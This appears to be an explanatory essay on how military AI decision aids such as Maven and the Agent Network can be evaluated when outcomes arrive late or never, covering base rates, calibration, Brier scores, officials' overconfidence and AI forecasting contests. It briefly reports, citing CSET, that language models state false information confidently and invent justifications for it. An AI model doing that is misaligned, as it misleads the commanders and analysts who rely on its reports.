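# Evaluating decision aids for the use of force and crises when outcomes come late or never

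## What the aids do and when anyone learns whether they were right

A decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that analyses information or recommends actions for the person making a decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for example to help air-defence crews spot objects in the sky and to calculate from fuel and speed how far an aircraft can fly. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives these as examples of the older kind, which follows fixed rules and returns the same output for the same input. The newer kind relies on artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning programs that extract statistical patterns from large sets of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how such a program reached its answer. People therefore judge it mostly by its results, which are hard to obtain in war. A weather forecaster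 can check tomorrow's rain forecast by tomorrow evening, but an officer who struck a building because software labelled it a weapons store may learn what was inside only months later, or never.

A decision aid gives its output to a person, who decides whether to use force. An autonomous weapon, under the Red Cross definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues adopt, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. Both may use the same image-recognition model but differ in how people are organised around the software. We can infer little from this about how hard the person thinks, since an officer who approves every suggestion within two seconds still counts as the decision-maker. Partly for this reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support", which implies that the software helps. They see many instances in which it seems to diminish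 the human role.

An aid is also harder to judge than a weapon that acts alone, because a person decides what to do with its output. An analyst may catch a wrong label, and a commander may ignore a sound warning. Whether the output was right and whether it improved the decision are therefore separate questions, and an aid can produce accurate outputs but fail to improve decisions.

### Three uses

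Target identification is the use whose output is easiest to check. The software takes in drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted communications, and labels an object or a place as, for example, a "rocket launcher" or "command post", often with a confidence score. An analyst confirms or rejects the label, and a commander decides whether to strike, usually after further vetting. Whether the label was correct is a matter of fact, but it depends on what was there at the moment of the strike. The launcher may have driven off since the camera passed, and a farmer's lorry may have parked in its place. A correct label is also not enough to make a strike lawful or wise, because that depends on who else was nearby and what the attack stood to gain. The software can also miss a launcher entirely, in which case there is no label to check.

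An aid that warns of attack takes in sensor readings and intelligence reports (radar tracks, the heat of a rocket motor, troop movements) and issues an alert, sometimes with a probability. Duty officers assess the alert and pass it up the chain, in the gravest cases to the head of government, who decides how to respond. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written by two employees of the software company Scale AI, describes a design in which the system responds to an odd reading from a crude sensor by pointing a better sensor at the same spot.

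What counts as a correct alert depends on what it is about. An alert that a missile is in the air is already true or false, and the missile's path obeys physics. But an alert that a neighbour's army will cross the border next week may come before the neighbour's government has made up its mind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same distinction between predictions from physical laws and predictions about people. Its analysts argue that we lack accurate models and directly observed data for predicting people, and that some of the doubt about what an enemy will do can never be removed.

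The third use is recommending a course of action, the military term for one of the plans a staff compares before a commander decides. If a rival's coastguard seized a ship, the software would take in the positions of both sides' forces, the government's aims and an estimate of the rival's intentions. It would return ranked plans, such as escorting the next convoy, blockading a port or negotiating, perhaps with a forecast for each. The commander or the political leadership would then choose. Tadross and Jonker want agents to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test such plans, and they cite their company's work on Thunderforge, a US military planning project. US Indo-Pacific Command intended to try Thunderforge tools against a simulated enemy in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*.

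It is much less clear what a correct answer would be here. A physics-based simulation can settle whether the escorts would reach the convoy in time, but not whether the rival would back down. A recommendation is a claim that one plan is better than the others, so checking it requires knowing how the others would have gone, since even a plan that ended well may have been the worse choice.

### What is in use in 2026

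Nadibaidze and colleagues review reported systems from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and from the United States. Of these, the American Maven Smart System has the fullest public description. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to have software search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes the wider programme, which includes the object-recognition models, from Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that combines the models' output with much other data. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

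The user sees a map and live video. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Analysts confirm or correct the labels. When a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story.

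A second layer consists of large language models, which generate text. A former chief technology officer of Maven, cited by CSIS, said that these models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven therefore extends from the first of the three uses into the third. An officer may see on the same platform a label identifying a lorry, which a patrol could verify, and an interpretation of the enemy's intent, which only someone in the enemy's headquarters could verify.

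The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to an official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven gives one shared display to everyone from the forward operator to the President. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, dates a further expansion of licences to 1 October. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with a lasting place in the budget, by the end of September.

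Maven had run on Claude, Anthropic's language model. After a dispute over the terms of use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September it was preparing to move all classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anyone who had tracked how accurately Claude assessed an adversary's intent would have to start again with its successor.

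Agent Network is newer and leaves more to the software. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced it in June 2026. Defense One (2026) describes an agent as an AI program that performs tasks on a user's behalf, such as running a scheduled search. The Department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which would make it a decision aid. The network builds on software from Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first applications are to be military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

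With the announcement, the Department promised rigorous testing, but it published no results and no date for fielding. Two months later, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, still described the agents' work in the future tense. They also explain why the promise will be hard to keep. A tester can give an image-recognition model the same picture twice, but an agent partly determines its own inputs, because it chooses which sources to query and uses each step's output as the next step's input. An agent that keeps a memory of earlier work, they argue, is no longer the system that was tested last week, even if no one has declared a change.

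### The terms for being right and wrong

Ground truth means the facts used to check an aid's output, such as whether a building was a school. In a laboratory test, it usually comes from people who labelled the pictures beforehand, so it includes their mistakes. In the field, somebody has to go and look, or wait for better evidence.

A false alarm, or false positive, is a report that something is present when it is not. A miss is a failure to report something that is present. The value of an alarm depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the thing occurs among all the cases considered.

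How far an officer can trust a program's flags depends on how common the targets are. Suppose a program finds nine in ten rocket launchers and wrongly flags one in a hundred ordinary lorries. In a military depot with 1,000 launchers and 1,000 lorries, it flags 900 launchers and ten lorries, so nearly every flag is right. In a province with ten launchers and 10,000 lorries, it flags nine launchers and 100 lorries, so only about one flag in twelve is right. The program's error rates are the same in both places, but launchers are much rarer in the province. A test report that gives "one per cent false alarms" can therefore mislead readers, because that figure is the share of lorries wrongly flagged. The share of flags that are false rises from about one per cent in the depot to more than ninety per cent in the province.

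Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a program or an analyst gives 90% to each of a hundred claims and about ninety turn out true, the claims are well calibrated. Calibration describes a whole set of claims, so one failed 90% claim doesn't show that it is poor, since one in ten should fail. Good calibration also doesn't make an aid useful. A program that reported the base rate of attack every morning, whatever the sensors showed, would be well calibrated but would never warn anybody of an attack.

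Overconfidence means being more certain than one's record justifies, as when someone claims to be 90% sure but is right 60% of the time. The person, the software or both can be overconfident. CSET warns that language models can state false information confidently, invent justifications for it, and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

All of these measures require known outcomes. To establish that claims given a 90% probability come true nine times in ten, somebody has to find out whether each claim was true.

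### Four ways in which feedback fails

Outcome feedback is information about what a decision led to. It often comes too late to be useful. Suppose an aid labels a house a bomb factory and aircraft destroy it that night. Seven months later, after the front has moved, investigators reach the rubble and find the ovens of a bakery. By then, the commander has a different post and the software has been updated several times. In the meantime, whatever caused the model to mislabel the bakery may have caused it to mislabel other houses. Many strikes can take place in that time. By the Pentagon's count, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days in one war.

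Some feedback comes immediately, but it can mislead. A Maven user who watches a strike on video learns whether the weapon hit the house, but the video may not show what the house was used for. After many direct hits, a staff could come to believe that it is choosing the right targets, when it has established only that its weapons hit where they are aimed.

Results may also arrive only for the option that somebody chose. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and they call such results selective outcomes. Suppose an aid scores ten suspected launch sites. The commander strikes the four with the highest scores and sends a patrol to inspect them, but nobody visits the other six. The record then covers only the sites where the aid was most certain and the commander agreed, so it omits any launcher that the aid scored low. A second patrol could still collect the missing facts. When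 the choice is between courses of action, however, the results of the rejected option never exist. If a government blockades a port and the crisis ends, no one can observe what would have happened had it negotiated.

Decisions based on an aid's prediction can also change the outcome it predicted. Suppose an aid warns of a raid on a border post, the army sends reinforcements, and the raiders see them and stay at home. In the log this looks like a false alarm, and an evaluator who trusted the log would mark the aid down for a warning that prevented a raid. It is just as possible that no raid was ever planned, and the log would be the same. A mistaken warning can also end up looking correct, if it leads one side to mobilise and the other side takes the mobilisation for preparation to attack and strikes first. More data of the same kind would not help in either case, because the evaluator needs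 to know what would have happened if nobody had responded.

Finally, the event may be too rare to provide a track record. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A system that has watched for a nuclear attack for decades may have raised false alarms, but it has never had a real attack to catch or miss. A system that was switched off would have been right on every one of those days, so the record can't be used to tell whether the system would detect an attack. Engineers can test the sensors on practice launches, and staffs can simulate the rest, but a simulated attack includes only what its designers thought of, and an enemy who wants surprise will look for something else. CSET points out that data about combat of any kind is limited, which limits what an AI system can predict about it.

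There are three views on how to judge the aids under these conditions. The first is that both people and software should record their judgments as probabilities, so that evaluators can score the ones whose outcomes become known. The second is that aids improve through use and should be compared with officers who work without them. The third is that each aid should be limited to the uses that tests can support. People who hold these views disagree about whether a good record on common events justifies trust in rare ones, and about what past strikes, including the one on a school in Minab, Iran, can teach. They also disagree about whether advice from a machine makes officers overconfident, and whether it pushes crises toward escalation, meaning a more intense or wider conflict, up to nuclear use.

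## The view that judgments should be recorded and scored

People who hold the first view want every analyst or program that advises on the use of force to state a probability before the outcome is known. Someone then records the probability and later compares it with what happened. The best-known advocates are Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied expert predictions since the 1980s, Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and David Mandel, a psychologist who has scored thousands of Canadian intelligence forecasts. They have written mostly about people, but their argument applies to software with little change, since many decision aids already attach a confidence score to what they report.

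Supporters of this view argue partly that vague language prevents scoring. In 1961 US military planners thought that the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba had about a thirty per cent chance of success. The Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds. When the landing failed, nobody could mark "a fair chance" right or wrong, because the phrase fits either result. A single estimate of thirty per cent also fits either result, but a set of them can be scored. Of fifty events given a thirty per cent chance, about fifteen should happen, and if forty did, the planners' estimates would clearly be too low.

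Records also help because memory is selective. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, cites Tetlock's finding that experts take full credit for judgments that look wise afterwards and explain away the ones that don't. People who do this learn little from experience, however much they have. Logging each judgment as a dated number makes it harder to claim undue credit or explain away judgments that turned out badly.

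Scoring also puts people and software on one scale. In the previous section, an aid labelled a house a bomb factory, and seven months later it turned out to be a bakery. If the log shows that the aid gave a probability of 90% and the analyst 70%, the discovery counts against both, but more heavily against the aid. If the log also holds probabilities for houses that nobody struck, an evaluator can score those too once a patrol finds out what the houses were. Scoring can't supply outcomes that nobody ever observes, but it lets an evaluator use those that are observed, even after the commander has moved on.

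Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, and so do not know how accurate they are or in which direction they err. Friedman notes that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

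### How the Brier score works

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

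Suppose an aid assigns a 90% probability to each of ten claims, and six prove true. Each true claim adds 0.01 (the square of 0.1) and each false one adds 0.81 (the square of 0.9), for a total of 3.30 and an average score of 0.33. If the aid had assigned 60% to the same claims, each true one would have added 0.16 and each false one 0.36, for a score of 0.24. Lower scores are better, and a program that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The aid therefore does worse than that program at 90% and slightly better at 60%, even though it has the same information in both cases.

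The score measures more than calibration. If five of ten suspected sites hold launchers, an analyst who gives every site a 50% chance scores 0.25. Another analyst gives 80% to five sites, four of which hold launchers, and 20% to the other five, one of which does. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better score, 0.16, because she can tell likely sites from unlikely ones. Researchers call this ability discrimination, and a calibrated forecaster who lacks it is of little use to a commander.

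Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can expect the best score by stating the probability she really believes. The Brier score is proper because it squares the error. Let p be the probability she believes and q the one she states. Her expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term reflects her uncertainty about the question, and her choice of q doesn't affect it. The first is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.25 by saying either 50% or 90%.

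If the rule instead averaged the gap between the stated probability and the outcome without squaring it, the same analyst would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly stating 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. An agency that used this rule would train its staff to exaggerate, and a firm that tuned its software to it would get exaggerated probabilities too. Even a proper rule encourages honesty only among people who care about the score, and an officer who expects to be promoted for sounding decisive may still say 90%.

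### What nearly 2,000 officials scored

Friedman has assembled by far the largest public body of probability estimates by national security officials. He surveyed 1,894 officials between 2015 and 2023 at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about three quarters were serving military personnel. Participation exceeded 90% in most groups, so it is unlikely that only keen or confident officials took part.

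Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were predictions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. In all, the officials made 63,130 assessments.

Statements the officials rated 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, which is close to the worked example above. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The officials gave higher probabilities, on average, to true statements than to false ones, so Friedman does not conclude that they were ignorant. But they lost the benefit of that knowledge by overstating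 their certainty, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty.

Officials were also especially prone to believe false statements, which Friedman calls a bias toward false positives. Statements they gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points. The gap was larger, at 33 points, for statements they gave a 90% chance.

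Friedman tested whether the wording of the questions caused this. He used 280 questions in two mirrored versions and randomly assigned which version each official saw. For example, some officials estimated how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated how likely the reverse was. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the sum exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. One explanation he offers is that people find it easier to imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false. He therefore advises analysts to divide their probability among several hypotheses. An analyst asked to confirm a single label on a targeting screen faces the same kind of one-sided question, though Friedman did not test screens.

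He also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. He randomly assigned 689 participants to read a short account, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier groups had been, and 643 to go straight to the questions. The reading took two minutes on average. Those who read it scored 0.274 and the others 0.291, and about nine tenths of the improvement came from greater caution. That is a useful gain for so little reading, but 0.274 is still worse than 0.25, the score the officials would have earned by answering 50 percent to every question. We also cannot tell how long the effect lasted, because each official took only one survey.

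Friedman himself treats the quiz answers as measures of intuition rather than of considered decisions, since officials put less effort into a survey than into a war. A quiz made up of surprising facts will also make even careful people look overconfident, and the mirrored questions correct for slanted wording but not for this. Still, the overconfidence appeared in all nineteen groups, in nearly every subset of the questions, and when officials used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Officials were even more overconfident in the 2,546 predictions than on the questions of fact, although Friedman could not match the two sets for difficulty. Officers' first impressions therefore seem to be overconfident, and they matter a good deal when there are only minutes to decide.

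A developer can correct an overconfident program more easily than a college can retrain its officers. If claims the program marks 90% come true 60% of the time, the developer can make it display 60% instead. But the correction works only while the cases stay similar. The program that was nearly always right in a depot full of launchers would need a different correction in a province with ten launchers.

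### Intelligence forecasts and the tournaments

Forecasts that intelligence analysts make in their everyday work have scored better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination, with senior analysts discriminating better than junior ones. One example in Policy Options, edited for secrecy, judged it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, which the researchers counted as a probability of one in ten. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, started with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and could translate 2,013 of them into numbers. Calibration was again very good, but these analysts tended to be less confident than their record justified.

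Canadian analysts erred toward caution, while Friedman's officials were very overconfident. Friedman suggests this is because an organisation can check its members' intuitions, and even overcorrect them. The questions probably also differed in difficulty. Analysts have some choice in what they forecast, and "no war within six months" is a fairly safe forecast for most pairs of countries. When the first Canadian results came out, Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed them but warned of "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier work in which experts had done worse. Friedman also reviews smaller American studies, whose results differ. In 199 judgments from US intelligence estimates on nuclear proliferation, analysts began overconfident and improved over time. In another 99 forecasts, they were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

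A tournament avoids the problem by putting the same questions to everyone. In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, began sponsoring one called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. A typical question, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, was whether a given president would leave office before a given date, and a typical answer was a 75% chance of yes. Tetlock led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited more than 2,000 people, who made nearly a million forecasts. They too were overconfident, though far less so than Friedman's officials. Events to which they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time.

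Tetlock's team also found that some people forecast much better than others, and called the best of them superforecasters. They could forecast events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a randomised comparison, an hour of online training improved people's forecasts. Advocates of scoring rely heavily on these results, since nobody could have identified the superforecasters or tested the training without scoring forecasts.

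### When the answers are slow

Forecasters in a tournament may wait months to learn whether they were right, which is too long for a staff comparing plans tonight. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge forecasters sooner.

Logic alone can expose some errors. If an aid gives 60% to an attack this month and 60% to no attack, we know before the month ends that at least one number is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such errors by treating the probabilities as prices. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the attack comes, and 60 cents for another worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the seller collects $1.20, pays back $1 and is certain to make 20 cents. The paper uses this guaranteed profit, calculated with a more elaborate pricing rule, to measure inconsistency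 with ten logical rules. Under the rule for conditional probabilities, an aid that gives 20% to mobilisation and 50% to an attack given mobilisation must give 10% to both happening.

They then compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had since resolved, using language models from 2024. Models that were more consistent tended to have better Brier scores. For the rule on conditional probabilities the correlation exceeded 0.9, but consistency with some other rules was a poor guide to accuracy. When they built a forecaster that adjusted its own answers to satisfy particular rules, its accuracy did not improve, and neither did its consistency on the other rules. Good forecasting thus seems to produce consistency, but a forecaster can be made more consistent on some rules without forecasting any better. An aid can also be perfectly consistent while relying on a false picture of the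 enemy. The checks still seem worthwhile as a screening test, because a staff could run them before any outcome is known, and an aid that fails badly should not be giving probabilities to a commander.

Tetlock and several colleagues devised reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can resolve in time or at all. The organisers recruit two groups of forecasters with good records and ask each member to predict the other group's median answer. They can pay the forecasters as soon as both groups have answered. If a forecaster thinks the other group is skilled and trying hard, her best guess at its median is her best guess at the truth, because its members are reasoning in the same way about her group. But both groups may share a mistake, and a forecaster who notices it will score worse if her answer corrects for it. If both groups have consulted the same language model, their agreement is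 much weaker evidence than it appears. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully, but nobody checks their answers against an actual outcome.

Evaluators can also test a forecaster on past events, which researchers call backtesting. They can score a program on thousands of questions at once because the answers are already available. But a language model's training data may have included reports of the outcome, a problem called leakage, which makes its "prediction" partly recall. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling the model to disregard everything after a certain date does not solve the problem, because models can't reliably identify the dates of what they have learned.

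Leakage can also come from the test materials. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a date-limited web search that still returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. The choice of questions can also leak information. Someone who writes questions from later news reports will write few about companies that have since closed, so a question about a company suggests that it survived.

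Evaluators commonly check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is uninformative. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Relative to a human crowd, four of the five did better on the earlier half, the pattern that auditors take for leakage. The innocent explanation is that a model has more information about the weeks near its cutoff than about later ones.

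Zhang and Stadie prove that, however many forecasts and outcomes there are, they cannot separate this effect from leakage without an outside reference. One such reference is the model's training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, while memorised answers stop abruptly at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in errors there is a sign of leakage. Another is a comparable model with an earlier cutoff, which cannot have seen the answers. When Zhang and Stadie planted leaked answers in a test model, their methods detected them and did not flag an otherwise identical model without them.

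Even partial leakage can distort a score badly. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would have given a 20% probability to an invasion that then took place, for a score of 0.64. If some trace of later news moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score drops to 0.16, cutting the error by three quarters. In Zhang and Stadie's analysis, the distortion is greatest for outcomes that surprised people at the time and that the training data covered well. Famous surprise attacks fit both descriptions, so testing a warning aid on them is especially prone to this distortion.

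### How AI forecasters compare with people in 2026

The most reliable results come from contests in which forecasters answer before the events happen, and AI systems have improved very quickly in these contests. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that in a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not significantly beat a forecaster who answered 50% to every question. In 2024 a combination of twelve language models was about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people. Superforecasters remained ahead on ForecastBench, a continuing test that includes questions drawn from data on armed conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put their lead at 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI systems would match them around November 2026.

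AI models seem to have matched superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the firm Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

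The comparison is weakened, though, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering different questions two years later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes that this human baseline has not been updated. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned to survey superforecasters again in the autumn.

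Contests in which people and programs compete at the same time do not have this weakness, and they point the same way. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open contest on a forecasting website, for the first time, and Hindustan Times reported that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Metaculus also matches a team of the ten best programs against ten professional forecasters. The programs trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. At least one sceptic has changed his mind: de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete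 with the best people, and now thinks they are close. (He works with an AI forecasting firm.)

On public questions with clear wording, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The live results are strong enough to show this without backtests. Claims that rest on backtests deserve less trust, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, does not treat them as conclusive.

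None of these contests tested an aid on the material it would receive in a headquarters, which includes classified reports, some of them possibly planted by an enemy. There is some reason to expect an aid to handle such material badly. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave language models recent news along with the question, and accuracy rose in some subject areas and fell in others. The models failed partly because they gave too much weight to rumours and to the most recent information. Later models may have improved, but a crisis produces many rumours, and a staff would want to see its own aid's scores on its own kind of material.

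### Bad luck and convenient questions

If a general gives a plan a 70% chance of success and it fails, his estimate may still have been sound, because plans with a 70% chance of success fail three times in ten. Concluding from the failure alone that he was wrong is an example of what psychologists call outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person could have known. Recording probabilities might make this bias worse, because every inquiry would have a number to hold against an unlucky officer. The American agencies that resisted collecting such data had a similar worry.

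Advocates reply that scoring, done properly, keeps people from being punished for bad luck. Friedman uses the losing general to argue that one should check whether generals win about 70% of all the battles they gave a 70% chance of winning. This check requires a fair number of judgments, and a very large number for rare events. A perfectly calibrated general who gives 70% to each of ten battles will win five or fewer about 15% of the time, so five wins in ten prove little. Fifty wins in a hundred would be very hard to attribute to luck. An agency that wants to avoid punishing bad luck should therefore report scores over many judgments and draw no conclusion from a single one. It is doubtful that any ministry could hold to this after a disaster, but without a log of judgments the inquiry would probably judge by the outcome anyway.

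The judgments also need to be fairly independent. A hundred forecasts about one war may all depend on one guess about one government, and if that guess is wrong, they fail together. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a current case in which top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. The scores alone don't show whether the usual method of starting from historical base rates is flawed, as some experts suspect, or whether one mistake spoiled many related forecasts, as others think.

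A harder objection is that scores come from questions that can be settled, and these are mostly short-term questions about what will happen. A staff choosing a course of action wants to compare what would happen if it escorted a convoy with what would happen if it negotiated. AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, and experts there thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters in late 2026.

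A commander needs to know what a decision would cause, and even an accurate conditional forecast may not show that. Governments tend to order blockades when a crisis is already severe, so war may follow blockades more often than it follows talks even if blockades do nothing to cause it. To separate a decision's effect from the circumstances that led to it, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real crisis. They have not yet shown whether skill at judging the effects of decisions in the game carries over to real governments.

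Distant questions raise a similar doubt. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers, including nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The early scores therefore did not show which group to believe about the later decades.

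Advocates can answer part of this by breaking a large question into small ones. A staff may wait months to learn whether a rival will back down, but it will know by Friday whether the rival's ships have left port by then, and it can score that forecast in the meantime. This helps only to the extent that the small questions bear on the large one, and deciding whether they do is itself a judgment. Scoring small questions is also better for finding faults than for certifying skill. Friedman's officials were overconfident about both facts and predictions, so if an officer's 90% claims about ship movements come true only 60% of the time, his commander has good reason to discount his 90% claims about the rival's intentions. But an officer or a program with an excellent record on ship movements may still be poor at predicting what the rival's leaders will do.

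## The view that aids improve through use and should be compared with unaided people

A ministry that wants to check a few hundred of an aid's judgments against outcomes before trusting it may wait years, and meanwhile its officers choose targets without the aid. People who hold the second view think this wait can do more harm than the aid's early mistakes would. They want to give aids to working staffs soon, correct the faults that turn up, and compare the results with what staffs achieve unaided. Some built Maven, including Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led it from 2017 to 2021. Others have studied it from outside, including Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), whose *Beyond Targeting* recommends putting such tools into command centres during real operations, partly so that engineers learn what goes wrong.

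### The human baseline

Unaided staffs have made grave mistakes. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on old maps and on databases that still listed the embassy at its former address. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the US commander there later listed fatigue and a high pace of operations among the causes. Advocates argue that an aid should be compared with tired people and outdated files, because a commander who turns down the aid will rely on them.

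Some of these errors are clerical. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs that plan air strikes with spreadsheets and slides, often with separate headquarters editing separate copies. If one headquarters moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, another working from an older copy may still bomb it. A shared database would prevent this and would hardly need AI. But if nobody updated the database, every headquarters would have the same wrong entry.

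Advocates make bolder claims about AI itself. Several appear in a history of Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. One member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". In August 2021 an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. Another team member later wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video, and people have since made a similar claim about the school in Minab.

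The Kabul claim is only partly plausible. Software that recognises people might have alerted the operators to the children nearby. But the operators' main error was misjudging what the driver was doing. They took his water containers for explosives, and a program that correctly labelled a car and a man would not have corrected them. The military could test the claim by running Maven's models on the archived video, mixed with ordinary footage to check for false alarms as well. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

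Waiting to use an aid also does harm that no casualty report would record, such as when nobody finds a launcher. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) argues that computer vision is mature, but that American intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people to examine imagery, which is now a strategic vulnerability. SCSP campaigns for faster adoption of technology, but the amount of unexamined imagery is enormous. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures.

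The baseline argument is sound as far as it goes, but it usually compares error rates, and a staff with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes if it orders more strikes. An unaided staff that errs in 10% of 100 strikes makes ten mistakes, while an aided staff that errs in 5% of 1,000 strikes makes fifty. This matters for Maven because CSIS describes the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the war with Iran as a tenfold increase on what was possible before. An advocate who cites a lower error rate therefore also has to argue that the additional strikes were worth making.

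### How the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven

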